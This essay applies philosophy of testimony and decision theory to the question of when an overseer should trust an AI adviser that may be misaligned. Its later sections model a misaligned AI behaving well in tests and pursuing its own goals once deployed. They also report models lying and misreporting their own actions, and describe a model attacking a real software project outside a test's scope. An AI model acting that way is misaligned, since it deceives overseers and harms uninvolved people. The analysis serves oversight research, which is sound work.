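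In *Practical Induction* (1997), the philosopher Elijah Millgram argued that people learn what to want, and that instrumentalism cannot allow for this. Buckareff, in *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, gives the example of someone who has found many pints of Guinness worth drinking and concludes that Guinness is worth drinking. He has generalised from particular judgements about what is worth doing, much as a scientist generalises from observations. Millgram thinks that testimony, like experience, can supply such judgements, so a friend's recommendation could give a person a new aim through good reasoning.

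Millgram describes instrumentalists as reasoning from desires that reasoning cannot revise. He objects that people cannot desire things at will. He argues that a desire can serve as a starting point for reasoning only if it commits the person to some further ground for it, whereas instrumentalists think that basic desires have no such ground. This argument does not seem decisive, because people cannot become hungry at will either, and hunger is not a conclusion from anything.

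Millgram has a better argument from new situations. In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, he says that instrumentalism works for creatures about as simple as migrating birds. Winter comes every year, so evolution can give birds a desire to fly south that appears at the right time. Humans keep inventing specialised activities, and evolution could not have supplied the goals of those activities in advance. Millgram took up philosophy expecting to establish lasting results. Other philosophers took every result apart, but he found both building and dismantling arguments enormously rewarding.

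The instrumentalist can reply that all this is prediction. The drinker predicts that he would enjoy a Guinness, and if he wants that sort of beer, he now knows how to get it. A friend who recommends Guinness also predicts what the hearer would want if he knew more about it. Millgram answers that the prediction is useful only to someone who already has a desire that fits it. In a new field, he says, "there will be no matching desire waiting to meet it". Buckareff is not sure this answer works.

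Suppose a birdwatcher tells the walker, who has no interest in birds, that it is worth learning to tell warblers apart by their songs. He admits that it takes a year of tedious work and that she might not find it especially pleasant even then. But he says, correctly, that by the end she would care about it as much as he does.

For an instrumentalist, the fact that the walker would come to want something does not give her a reason to pursue it. If a drug would make her want to count blades of grass, an accurate forecast of its effect would give her no reason to take it. The instrumentalist could rule out the drug by counting only desires formed through better information. But a year among birdwatchers would both inform the walker and train her to care about differences she now finds trivial, and it is hard to say how much of her new interest would come from each.

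The reply works better if the walker has a more general aim. Most people want to do things they will later be glad to have done, without knowing what those things are. The birdwatcher's word bears on that aim just as the stranger's word bears on getting home. Millgram thinks people's desires cannot be general enough to guide them in new fields, but the walker does not have to know what makes birdwatching worthwhile if she can rely on people who have tried it.

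But she should ask how many people gave it up, since the people she meets with binoculars are those who stayed. Millgram also recommends trying parts of a large goal before committing to it, and a morning with borrowed binoculars would require very little of her. Bare testimony can easily justify such a trial even when it is too weak to justify a year's work.

If an agent has no general aim of this kind and wants only to get home, the birdwatcher's claim gives it no reason, however reliable he is. Millgram's argument therefore counts against instrumentalism as an account of people, who often seem to learn from one another what matters. It does not show that an agent with fixed aims would be mistaken to ignore the birdwatcher.

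### Requests and threats

"Take the road" might be a request. Enoch argues by elimination that requests trigger reasons people already have. Something must explain why his asking a colleague to read his draft gives the colleague a reason to read it. Having the reason could simply consist in his having asked, as some religious believers think that having an obligation consists in God's having commanded something. Enoch finds that incredible for his own requests. The only alternative he sees is that the colleague already had a reason to read the draft if asked.

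Enoch thinks the speaker's intentions make requests special. The speaker intends to give the hearer a reason and communicates this intention. He also intends the hearer to recognise it, and intends the reason to depend on that recognition. If the colleague reads the draft only because the head of department overheard the request and would be annoyed by a refusal, Enoch has got what he asked for, but his request has not worked as he intended. By contrast, if a man says "do it or I will kill you", and his victim responds exactly as he would to a bystander's warning about a killer, the threat has succeeded completely.

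These intentions are not enough to create a reason. Enoch borrows a case in which a brutal dictator's young son gives someone an order, and the father will hurt innocent people if that person disobeys. The person has a strong reason to obey, but it is his standing reason to prevent harm, not a standing reason to do what the child says.

The philosopher Ezequiel Monti objects that an account like Enoch's cannot properly distinguish requests from threats. The problem might arise in an invented case where a vain gangster tells a shopkeeper to close early, and will have him beaten unless his reason for closing is that the gangster told him to. The gangster has all the intentions Enoch lists, and the shopkeeper has a standing reason to avoid a beating, yet this is plainly a threat. Enoch requires the reason to depend on the speaker's intention "in an appropriate way". This may exclude the gangster,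 but Enoch would then need to explain what makes the dependence appropriate.

Monti also argues that the account cannot explain why requests do not give people reasons for belief. The stranger can ask the walker to take the road as a favour, but he cannot ask her to believe, as a favour, that the bridge is down. Monti concludes that requests give reasons directly, without triggering a reason the person already had.

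An instrumentalist cannot accept that conclusion, but she does not need a sharp line between requests and threats. In both cases she asks what will happen if she complies and if she refuses. Enoch says that a threat and a warning give equally strong reasons when all else is equal. All else is often not equal for someone who will meet the speaker again, because giving in to a threat can encourage more threats. She can also explain why belief is different. Taking the road may please the stranger, but pleasing him has no effect on the bridge.

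Of the accounts of requests, Daniel Weltman's comes closest to instrumentalism. In *What Makes Requests Normative*, Weltman (2023) argues that a request gives a reason only by revealing information. Someone who asks for the salt shows that he wants it, and the hearer would have had the same reason to pass it if she had learned this some other way. Weltman admits that almost nobody likes this view. One objection is that it leaves unclear why people make requests when they could just state their wishes.

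Insincere requests favour Weltman's account. Suppose a speaker accepts an offer of $5 to ask Val for a book that the speaker does not want. If Val heard the offer, the request gives Val no reason to hand over the book. If Val did not hear the offer, handing over the book is as sensible, given Val's evidence, as if the request were sincere. On Enoch's account, the request may give no reason in either case, because the speaker may lack the required intentions.

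Mossé argues in *How Requests Create Reasons* that requests do more than inform, and that they create reasons because treating them as reasons helps people fulfil open-ended duties. Someone with a duty to help strangers some of the time can always put it off until the next stranger, but once a lost stranger in the subway asks her for directions, she needs a particular reason to refuse. An instrumentalist recognises no such duties, but she may want to help people and know that she tends to put it off. A policy of helping whenever someone asks, unless there is a particular reason not to, would then serve her aim better than deciding case by case.

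### Orders from someone who knows better

The philosopher Joseph Raz justifies authority in a similar way. As Mossé summarises his view, a command creates a duty when and because obeying it helps the hearer respond better to reasons that already apply to her. Raz adds that the order replaces those reasons in her deliberation. Suppose a ranger closes the short path after considering the height of the river. A walker who treats the order and the river's height as two separate reasons to take the road counts the height twice. Enoch takes Raz to be explaining which conditional reasons people have before anyone gives an order. On this reading, the walker already had a reason to obey anyone whose orders would help her respond better to her other reasons.

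Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's idea to belief. On her view, known as preemption, when a hearer recognises someone as an authority on a question, the authority's belief replaces the hearer's own reasons for believing any particular answer. Jennifer Lackey and others defend the rival total evidence view, on which a hearer should weigh an expert's word along with everything else she knows.

Suppose that after heavy rain the bridge is equally likely to be standing or down. The ranger is right nine times in ten. The walker, judging by the sound of the river, is right seven times in ten, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree 34 per cent of the time, and the ranger is right in about four-fifths of those cases. If the walker always follows the ranger, she is right 90 per cent of the time. If she follows her own judgement in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, she is right only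 80 per cent of the time. This is a strong argument for preemption, because people who reserve the right to overrule a better judge often do worse than people who always defer.

But a walker who weighed the evidence properly would not overrule the ranger at random. She would always think the ranger more likely to be right, just less confidently when they disagreed. Suppose the ranger says that the bridge is intact, but the river sounds to the walker as if the bridge must be down. Under preemption, her probability that it is down is 0.1, so she takes the short path. If she weighs both pieces of evidence, the probability is about 0.206, just above her switching point of 0.2, so she takes the road.

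On these figures, weighing does better by only about 0.2 points, and that advantage depends on her knowing how good her own judgement is. If she is actually right only six times in ten, the correct probability is about 0.14, and she loses an average of 1.7 points by taking the road. A walker who overrates her hearing may therefore do better to ignore the river.

An instrumentally rational agent should accept the total evidence view as an account of what her evidence supports. She can also adopt preemption as a rule of thumb for cases where trying to weigh the evidence herself would probably do more harm than good. If the ranger has already taken the sound of the river into account, both views may lead to the same conclusion, because the walker's evidence adds nothing new.

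A common objection to preemption is that it permits blind trust. If the ranger's word replaced all the walker's other reasons, she would seem to have no basis for doubting a ranger who told her it was safe to swim across the flooded river. Defenders of preemption can reply that her own knowledge still helps her decide whether this person is an authority. That is reasonable, but it means she has to weigh evidence before she can defer, and she may still be unsure whether the person is an authority. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that the woman in a green jacket is a ranger. If the woman is a ranger, the walker would adopt the woman's probability of 0.9 that the bridge is standing, and otherwise she would stay at 0.5. She should therefore settle on 0.82, and copying the figure of 0.9 would make sense only if she were certain that the woman was a ranger.

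The same reasoning limits how far an instrumentalist can accept Raz's view of orders. She can obey an order she suspects is mistaken if the ranger is usually the better judge. But if she can see the bridge standing, and getting home quickly is all she cares about, an order based on the belief that it is down gives her no reason to turn back, apart from any penalty for disobedience. Raz's view also covers reasons that apply to people regardless of what they care about. A ranger might close the path to protect nesting birds. If the walker cares about neither the birds nor any fine, she has no instrumental reason to obey.

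The walker often also has to rely on testimony to find out whom to obey. If a man says "I am the ranger", his word alone may be very good evidence. If a real ranger would almost always say this and only one other man in a thousand would, the likelihood ratio is nearly 1,000. The ratio would be much lower near the inn if the innkeeper paid people to pose as rangers and close the path.

Even a genuine expert can be hard to evaluate. Millgram points out in *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor* that people in a society of specialists depend on work they cannot assess, done to standards they do not share. The walker can check what a ranger said about a bridge by going to look at it, but a client may have to ask another specialist whether the first one did a good job.

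## When is it rational to act on the word of an AI that may not serve its overseer's interests?

Suppose the walker has no ranger to ask, but an AI system on her phone has access to a camera by the river. It tells her that the bridge is down. She can't see the camera's picture, so this is bare testimony. She is also the system's overseer, meaning that it is supposed to serve her and she decides whether to act on what it says.

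An AI's answer is normally cheap talk too because, as *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) points out, an AI adviser usually sees the facts before it answers and cannot bind itself to a reporting policy that outsiders have verified. The walker knew how far the mountain hut warden's wishes differed from hers, but she may have no idea what an AI system's aims are. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) observe in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that nobody directly chooses the behaviour or abilities of such systems, because both emerge from training.

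### Knowledge, honesty and interests

The walker may doubt the system for three reasons. It may not know the facts, perhaps because ice covers the camera. It may know that the bridge is standing but say that it is down. Or it may misunderstand or disregard what she wants, as when it truthfully tells her that the bridge is standing but leaves out that the path beyond it is under water.

Different evidence bears on each doubt. She can learn about the system's knowledge by checking its past reports against the bridge. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a system can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks, so passing a hard test shows ability. Honest answers in a test are weaker evidence that the system will be honest later, because a dishonest system can give them too.

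*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes a system's competence from its alignment with human goals. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) similarly distinguishes competence from responsiveness to the people who depend on a source, and adds that competence includes knowing one's own limits. A system that is right about bridges 95 per cent of the time could still be a poor guide if it sounds equally sure when it is wrong.

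An overseer can also doubt that a system serves their interests without doubting its honesty. A system with aims of its own may have no reason to lie about a bridge. Even a perfectly honest system may recommend the wrong route because it has misjudged the walker's payoffs, as the ranger did in overestimating how bad a wasted trip would be. An overseer who is unsure of a system's aims should therefore prefer to ask it for facts rather than recommendations, although the system can still choose which facts to mention.

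### Whether anyone answers for what the system says

Assurance accounts require a speaker to take responsibility for what he says, and it is doubtful that an AI system can do this. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that if machines cannot bear responsibility for what they do, their outputs cannot serve as reasons for belief in the way human testimony does. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something is an action and that only moral agents can give one another reasons. An online essay, *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that readers want to engage with the thinking behind the words, and that text from language models lacks the relevant kind of thinking.

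*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating a chatbot as a proxy for someone else, such as its developer, does not close the gap in responsibility for what it says, and that this responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. Either chatbots do not really speak, then, or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

An instrumentally rational walker can leave this dispute open. A thermometer takes no responsibility for the temperature, but she can still use it to decide what to wear. Marchal and colleagues likewise hold that an AI system's outputs can justify a belief if they reliably track the truth, whether or not the system understands anything. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, proposes classifying beliefs acquired from chatbots by whether the user takes the output at face value, rather than by what kind of thing the chatbot is. *Credible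 LLMs* (2025) sets a lower standard for advice than trustworthiness. A credible system provides information relevant to the user's decision but doesn't have to supply a conclusive reason for acting.

But the walker loses some evidence if nobody is accountable for the answer. The word of Roberto's doctor about his infection was worth something because she would have to answer for a mistake. As far as anyone knows, an AI system has no fear of being held responsible. If its developer would have to pay damages for false reports, the developer has a motive to train and test the system carefully, though this constrains any particular sentence much less than a doctor's conscience does. The walker also can't use the figures for how often people lie when it benefits them, since those came from people. She has to rely on the system's record, the developer's incentives and whatever she can find out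 about the bridge for herself.

### Truthful, or as harmful as possible

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, ask how someone should use advice without knowing what a bad adviser would want. In their model, the adviser truthfully reports its probabilities with a known alignment probability, α. Otherwise it may send any message at all, and the hearer prepares for whichever messages would hurt her most. She chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed value, which is:

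α × (value if the reports are truthful) + (1 − α) × (lowest value that any reports could produce)

Suppose the system on the walker's phone knows for certain whether the bridge is down. Doing its worst would then mean reversing the truth. At the original payoffs, she averages 9.4 by following a truthful system, 1.6 by following one that reverses the truth, and 7 by ignoring it and taking the short path. She should therefore follow the system only if

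9.4α + 1.6(1 − α) > 7

α > 5.4/7.8 ≈ 0.692

This is the same 69 per cent that she needed with a stranger who might be systematically reversing the truth. She can't avoid the requirement by believing the opposite of what a probably misaligned system tells her, because in the worst case the system would expect that and tell her the truth.

Now suppose that anyone who reaches the broken bridge at dusk may fall, and that a fall is worth −2,000. The short path is then worth −191 on average, so the road, which is worth 4, becomes the walker's default. She can accept "the bridge is down" from anyone, since it only confirms the route she would have taken. "It is safe" is dangerous because a system doing its worst would say it exactly when the bridge is down. Trusting the system is worth 9.4 if it is truthful and −196.4 if it does its worst, so "it is safe" should move her only if α, her confidence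 that the system is aligned, is above 200.4/205.8, or about 0.974. If she is 95 per cent sure, trusting it has a guaranteed value of only −0.89, so she should still take the road.

Both thresholds come from one formula. Let G be the average amount she gains by taking the road when the adviser's information favours it, and L the average amount she would lose by taking it on all other occasions. The minimum alignment probability is the larger of G and L, divided by their sum. At the original stakes, G = 0.1 × 24 = 2.4 and L = 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. With the dangerous fall, G rises to 200.4 and L stays the same. If she lost 50 by reaching a broken bridge, she would be undecided between the routes beforehand, G and L would be equal, and any alignment probability above one half would be enough. The minimum can never be lower than one half in a choice between two options.

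The walker also needs to be surer that the system is truthful when it knows less, because a truthful system can then do less for her. If, at the original stakes, the system is only as well informed as the careful stranger, who missed a fifth of broken bridges and raised a false alarm over one sound bridge in twenty, G falls to 1.65 and L to 4.65, and she needs an alignment probability of 0.738. If the system is instead only as well informed as the ranger whose probability that the bridge was down was 0.02, 0.1 or 0.5, she needs 0.81.

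Dworczak and Smolin prove that, with only two options and no private information, the hearer should generally trust every report or none. If the walker followed warnings at random half the time, she would halve both her gain from a truthful system and her loss to a bad one, so if always following them was a bad policy, this would be too. Treating a reported probability of 0.99 as if it were 0.8 wouldn't help either, because both are above her switching point of 0.2 and she would still take the road.

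### Trusting moderate reports and capping extreme ones

Partial trust becomes useful when the hearer has finer-grained choices or evidence of her own. Dworczak and Smolin show that every optimal policy then amounts to choosing a trust region, a set of reported probabilities that the hearer takes at face value. If a report falls outside the region, she replaces it with the point on the edge that would lead to the best decision if the report were true. With two possible states of the world, the region is a range around her initial probability, and she treats any report beyond it as if it were the nearer end.

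One of the paper's examples is a doctor deciding whether to send a patient for more tests. She examines the patient, and an AI system reads the X-ray. Sickness and health are equally likely beforehand, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the probability that the system is aligned is 0.5 or less, she should ignore it. The paper's formula gives a trust region of 0.36 to 0.64 when that probability is 0.75, and 0.08 to 0.92 when it is 0.99.

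Suppose her examination leaves her 20 per cent sure that the patient is sick, and the system reports 99 per cent. Taking both at face value would make her 96 per cent sure. But with an alignment probability of 0.75, she should treat the report as 64 per cent. That brings her only to 31 per cent, so she should not order the tests. If her examination had left her at 40 per cent, the same capped report would have brought her to 54 per cent, and she should order them. The system's report can change her decision, but only if her own evidence gives it some support.

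Extreme reports deserve this treatment because a system working to mislead her would choose them. If its information shows that the patient is healthy, it does the most damage by reporting the highest probability of sickness that she will act on. It gains nothing from moderate reports, so in the equilibrium that Dworczak and Smolin describe, only truthful systems make them. A report of 99 per cent might come from either kind of system, and a Bayesian who allowed for both would put the probability of sickness at 64 per cent.

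The region of reported probabilities that the doctor should accept also shifts with the stakes. If missing a sick patient is worse than ordering unnecessary tests, the doctor should accept higher probabilities of sickness than before and be more sceptical of low ones. The walker who might fall has a similar reason to doubt reassurance more than warnings.

### How little alignment can be enough

With only two possible states of the world, advice can be worthless if the alignment probability, α, is one half or less. If α is one half and a misaligned system always reverses the truth, the walker is as likely to hear "down" when the bridge is sound as when it is down, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If α is lower, a misaligned system can make the advice equally uninformative by reversing the truth only some of the time.

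When there are more options, a misaligned adviser has to spread its lies among the wrong ones. In Peter Singer's example, only one of ten buses goes where the hearer wants to go. Suppose an adviser names the right bus with probability 0.15. Each of the other nine then has an average chance of about 0.094, so she should take the bus it names, although that bus will probably be the wrong one. An adviser that knows the right bus is useful to her whenever α is above one tenth. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the minimum α for advice to be useful always lies between one half and one divided by the number of possible states.

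The lower limit applies only when the adviser's knowledge is detailed enough and the hearer has enough options. If the adviser knows only whether the right bus is red or blue, its two possible reports are as easy to jam as "down" and "sound", and the minimum returns to one half. If the hearer must choose between taking the number 3 bus and walking, the two-option rule applies and α must be above one half. The example also assumes that every wrong bus is equally harmless. If one had faulty brakes, a system working against her would name that bus.

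### Ten copies with the same answer

Asking the system again, or asking several copies of it, may not help a walker who finds 0.692 too demanding. Suppose α is 0.6 and a misaligned system says the opposite of the truth. A warning from the system then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which is below the 2.25 she needs to turn back. If the system repeats the warning ten times, the ratio is still 1.5, because an aligned system would repeat a true warning and a misaligned one would repeat a false one.

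If an AI's misalignment comes from training, asking several copies is no better than asking one, since each copy inherits the flaw. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) treats copies with identical memories, in situations they cannot tell apart, as following the same policy. Three systems whose alignment was independent would have a combined ratio of about 3.4, and the walker should heed them.

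Agreement among copies can still reduce doubt about what they know. If each copy looks at a different picture of the river and makes its own occasional mistakes, several matching reports make a misreading unlikely. But as long as the copies all share the same alignment, the likelihood ratio can't exceed α/(1 − α), which is 9 when α is 0.9. If the walker starts with a probability of 0.1 that the bridge is down, no number of warnings from copies can raise it above 0.5.

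Even a small chance that the systems share a flaw can greatly weaken the evidence from their agreement. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that several systems are all aligned or all misaligned together, and otherwise their alignment is independent, with α still at 0.6. If four systems warn her and none dissents, the combined ratio is about 2.8, which is high enough for her to act. If ten do so, the ratio *falls* to about 1.6, which is too low. Ten independent systems would very rarely all agree, since some of them would probably be misaligned. Unanimity is therefore evidence that their alignment is linked, in which case ten warnings are little better evidence than one.

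Asking the systems about one another might sometimes help. Bergemann and colleagues show that scoring agents on their reports about each other can make them honest if their beliefs about each other differ. But the beliefs of identical copies may not differ.

### Where the alignment probability comes from

Dworczak and Smolin take α as given, but finding it is most of an overseer's problem. Her impressions may mislead her, because people tend to expect an AI to do what they or other people would do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports experimental evidence of both tendencies and uses a model to show how they can distort decisions about what to delegate.

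Testing seems a better source of evidence unless the system can recognise a test. If it can, a misaligned system that aims to be deployed will behave well in every test and pursue its own goals once deployed. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves α unchanged.

Chen and colleagues propose making tests indistinguishable from real use and preventing the AI from remembering earlier ones. A misaligned AI must then behave well to pass a test, but if the task is real, behaving well forfeits its only chance to achieve its goals.

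Suppose a misaligned system gains R from behaving badly in real use, loses 1 from behaving well there, and gets 0 if the overseer never deploys it. She will deploy it only if it behaves well in all of N tests. It can't tell the occasions apart, so it behaves well with the same probability, q, on each. Its average payoff is

q^N × [R(1 − q) − q]

which is highest when q = NR/((N + 1)(R + 1)). The next table shows what follows if α is 0.6 before testing.

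| Gain from behaving badly (R) | Tests (N) | Chance that a misaligned system passes them all | α after it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 0.857 |
| 1 | 10 | under 0.1% | over 0.999 |
| 9 | 10 | 13% | 0.918 |

In the last row, the overseer can act on the system's warning at the original stakes but should not accept "it is safe" when a fall means a loss of 2,000. A system that badly wants deployment is also more patient and takes more tests to expose. But it would behave well about 82 per cent of the time in real use, because it couldn't tell that the tests were over. Chen and colleagues call this "disciplining" and the removal of misaligned systems "screening".

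They also show that screening can still work, with enough tests, when the system gets imperfect clues about whether a task is real. To screen testimony, the overseer needs test questions that she already knows the answers to but that look to the system like the ones she can't check. Such questions will be hardest to find where she most needs help. Staging convincing tests also makes it harder for the system to believe the developer's sincere offers.

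An overseer should also be careful about using the same value of α for every question. A system might tell the truth about the bridge because it has nothing to gain from lying, but lie about whether its developer should replace the system.

### Whether to prepare for the worst

A misaligned system need not be hostile. Its goal might have nothing to do with the walker, or faulty training might have made its answers useless but not malicious. Dworczak and Smolin acknowledge this. They use the worst case because the hearer cannot rule out any output from a misaligned system, not because they expect such systems to try to harm her.

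The loss from this caution depends on the stakes. The table shows how likely the system must be to be aligned for the walker to rationally act on its word, under three assumptions about what a perfectly informed but misaligned system would do.

| What a misaligned system does | To heed "it is down" at the original stakes | To heed "it is safe" if a fall costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Says the opposite of the truth | 0.692 | 0.974 |
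| Always says whatever would change her route | 0.556 | 0.973 |
| Picks an answer at random | 0.385 | 0.948 |

At the original stakes, a walker who prepares for the worst can end up ignoring advice she would do better to follow. If α is 0.6 and a misaligned system would only answer at random, following it is worth 7.84 and ignoring it is worth 7. When a fall means a loss of 2,000, following the system is rational only if the probability of alignment is roughly 0.95 or more, under any of the three assumptions. Even a random "it is safe" is then so dangerous that she gains little by working out which kind of misalignment she faces.

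An instrumentally rational agent should use whatever she knows about how the system might fail, and prepare for the worst only to the extent that she lacks such knowledge. If she has good reason to think that the system's faults are random, she would throw away useful advice by following the worst-case rule. The rule is more attractive when the adviser may be cleverer than she is, because she could easily be wrong about what it would do. Dworczak and Smolin show that, under some technical conditions, an ordinary Bayesian agent would also choose the cautious policy if she expected a hostile adviser to follow a particular strategy.

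*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* uses averages where Dworczak and Smolin use the worst case. Many people who would rather not pay a financial adviser's fees still let one invest for them, because the adviser's skill is worth more than the fees. The paper proves that handing over *every* possible decision requires near-perfect alignment, meaning that once the overseer learned what the agent believed and wanted, she would have to agree with its preferences between any two actions. Handing over a particular kind of decision can be sensible with much less alignment.

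The paper also considers an agent's reach, the set of actions available to it. An AI system that could call a boat to meet the walker might be worth using even if it served her interests imperfectly. But it might also get into situations that she would never have faced on her own, such as a high-stakes negotiation. Reach matters less when the system only informs her, because she still chooses from her own options.

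### Limiting what the adviser can influence

Another way to guard against an AI adviser that may be misaligned is to control what it knows. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a designer who decides which facts about patients to show an AI system that is either aligned or seeks to do harm. In Dworczak and Smolin's model, by contrast, the system's information is fixed and the hearer decides how to use its reports. They add that she should not share her own evidence with the system, since a misaligned one could use it against her.

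Fudenberg and Liang give an example in which 40 per cent of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0. The designer gives the system an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, without knowing how it relates to their need. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the system reports this. At worst, the system falsely reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody else does. This fits the known total of 40 per cent, so the designer cannot detect the false report and treats 60 per cent of patients, none of whom need it.

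The designer can reduce the danger by showing the system an attribute that separates just under a fifth of the patients from the rest. The total number of patients who need treatment is known, and even if all of them were in the larger group, they would make up slightly less than half of it. No believable report could therefore persuade the designer to treat everyone in that group.

| What the designer shows the system | Value if aligned | Value if misaligned | Best when α is |
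|---|---|---|---|
| The attribute that splits patients 40 to 60 | 0.4 | −0.6 | above 2/3 |
| An attribute that picks out just under a fifth | about 0.2 | about −0.2 | between 1/2 and 2/3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | below 1/2 |

A compromise is possible here that wasn't possible for the walker, because knowing the total limits the lies a system can tell without exposing itself. If fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of the patients needed treatment, the compromise would generally have no advantage, and the designer should show the system everything useful or nothing, depending on whether α is above one half.

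The walker has only one bridge to ask about, but a park authority that receives daily reports could use the same idea. If its records show that the bridge is down one day in ten, the authority would soon detect a system that reported it down every other day, but would miss one that reported the right number of closures on the wrong days.

### Weighing an AI's word with other evidence

Defenders of preemption recommend adopting a human authority's answers outright and no longer considering one's own evidence. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that an overseer should not defer to an AI system this way, even if she has settled on a high probability that it is aligned and it has an excellent record. He grants that some AI systems may count as authorities, but thinks their outputs should contribute to a user's reasons and not replace them.

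Lange thinks the usual objections to preemption are stronger for AI. An AI system, like a human expert, can miss something the user knows, but a user impressed by the system's record may assume that it has already taken everything into account. People can become trapped in a community that trusts the wrong authorities, and a system that also selects what they read can make this harder to notice, particularly if its answers never show hesitation or doubt. And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with a system's unexplained verdict is left without grounds for her diagnosis.

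He proposes that a user should normally defer to a system with a proven advantage, but should withhold or reconsider deference in any of these cases:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

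Checking for these four warning signs departs less from preemption than it first seems, since a user who finds none of them defers. An instrumentalist can still see the point of checking, because it takes less effort than weighing everything afresh each time. Lange adds that it keeps experts in practice, which also has instrumental value. A walker who always follows her phone may lose the ability to hear that the river is in flood, and with it her means of noticing when the phone is wrong.

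But his conditions mostly concern the system's competence. A capable system waiting for an important occasion to mislead its user could satisfy all four. It would be working within its field, its record would be clean, and the authorities consulted might be copies of itself. An overseer therefore needs a separate estimate of the system's alignment, and can use the trust region to combine that estimate with Lange's advice. The doctor caps the system's report according to how far she trusts it, then combines the capped figure with her own findings by Bayes' rule. Dworczak and Smolin prove that she never gains by giving her own evidence more or less weight than that rule does.

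## How truthful are AI advisers, and how do people act on what they say?

Whether the walker should act on her phone's warning depends on how often similar systems make such claims when the claims are false. Researchers have begun to measure this for language models and to study how people act on the answers.

### Language models in the hut warden's place

*Truthful AI Advisors* reports an experiment that put eight language models in the position of the hut warden, who knows how bad the weather is and wants the walker to carry a little more than she needs. In each of 39,569 trials, a model was given a number between 0 and 1 and told that it would do best if the hearer chose that number plus a known bias. It then sent one message. The researchers scored how much the messages revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

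With a bias of 0.01, a perfectly strategic speaker could reveal at most 0.53, and the models scored about 0.96. With a bias of 0.12, the maximum is 0.18, and they scored about 0.82. The models revealed less as their interests diverged from the hearer's, as the theory predicts, but always far more than the theoretical maximum.

They did this by stating the truth plus their bias. A walker who knows that the bias is 0.12 can subtract it and pack correctly, but this would not work with a strategic warden. If she isn't sure whether a model adds its bias or reports honestly, she can subtract half the bias. Her estimate is then off by 0.06 either way, for a loss of 0.0036, compared with 0.0144 if she picks one assumption and is wrong.

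Some of the models could have been more strategic. When the researchers told them how many intervals the theory allows, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent. The four models not built for step-by-step reasoning almost never did. The researchers also asked for two more intervals than the theory allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes ignored the request and gave the correct intervals, which suggests it had worked them out. GPT-5.5 used the impossible number, so it may only have been following a pattern.

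The hearer in this experiment was a statistical program that had already learned what each model's messages usually meant. Against such a hearer, a model loses less by revealing the truth than by being as vague as the warden, so candour also served the model's own interest. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models are honest by nature, or what they would do if vagueness served them better. Nor would it be safe for a walker to trust them, because if she took a model's figure at face value, she would carry exactly the amount the model was aiming for.

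### When someone tells the model what to recommend

How far to rely on a model's advice also depends on who wrote its instructions. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to advise people choosing between two investment funds, one of which was always the better buy. Asked neutrally which fund was better, the model was right in 99 per cent of 1,000 test cases. In the experiment, the researchers told it to promote a fund they had picked at random, so it argued for the worse fund about half the time, although it could have identified the better one.

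If the neutral model's rare mistakes are equally common in both directions, its recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 99. A recommendation that follows a random instruction has a ratio of 1. If an investor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has given the chatbot such an instruction, the ratio falls to about 16. At a 50 per cent chance, it falls to 2.9. Her main uncertainty is then about the company that runs the chatbot, and testing the model's knowledge of funds would do little to reduce it.

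In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) told models to argue for particular answers to questions about physics, probability and logic, and explicitly allowed them to make false statements. Models made false statements in 94 per cent of conversations when they argued for a wrong answer, compared with 7 per cent when they argued for a right one.

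Models admitted that the other answer was correct in 8 per cent of the conversations in which they were defending a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they were defending a right one. An admission was therefore more than 100 times as likely if the model's assigned answer was false, which makes it excellent evidence that the answer is false. But hearers can't count on getting an admission. GPT-4.5, the model in the first three experiments, made all of them, and the newer GPT-5 made none in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the questions that produced the most admissions before testing GPT-5, but even on the remaining questions, GPT-4.5 had made admissions in 4.6 per cent of the conversations in which it was defending a wrong answer.

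All these models were following instructions, so the figures do not measure how often models deceive people on their own initiative. In experiments that let language models misreport their own actions, some have done so without being told to lie, and more often when the lie would benefit them. Models that reason better have tended to lie more.

### Saying that an act would do harm, and doing it

An overseer may also want to rely on what a model says about its own conduct. A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives her reason for caution. While AISI was measuring the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, the model tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test (AISI 2026). No harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026),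 Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off, so nine in 43 does not estimate how the model behaves in ordinary use.

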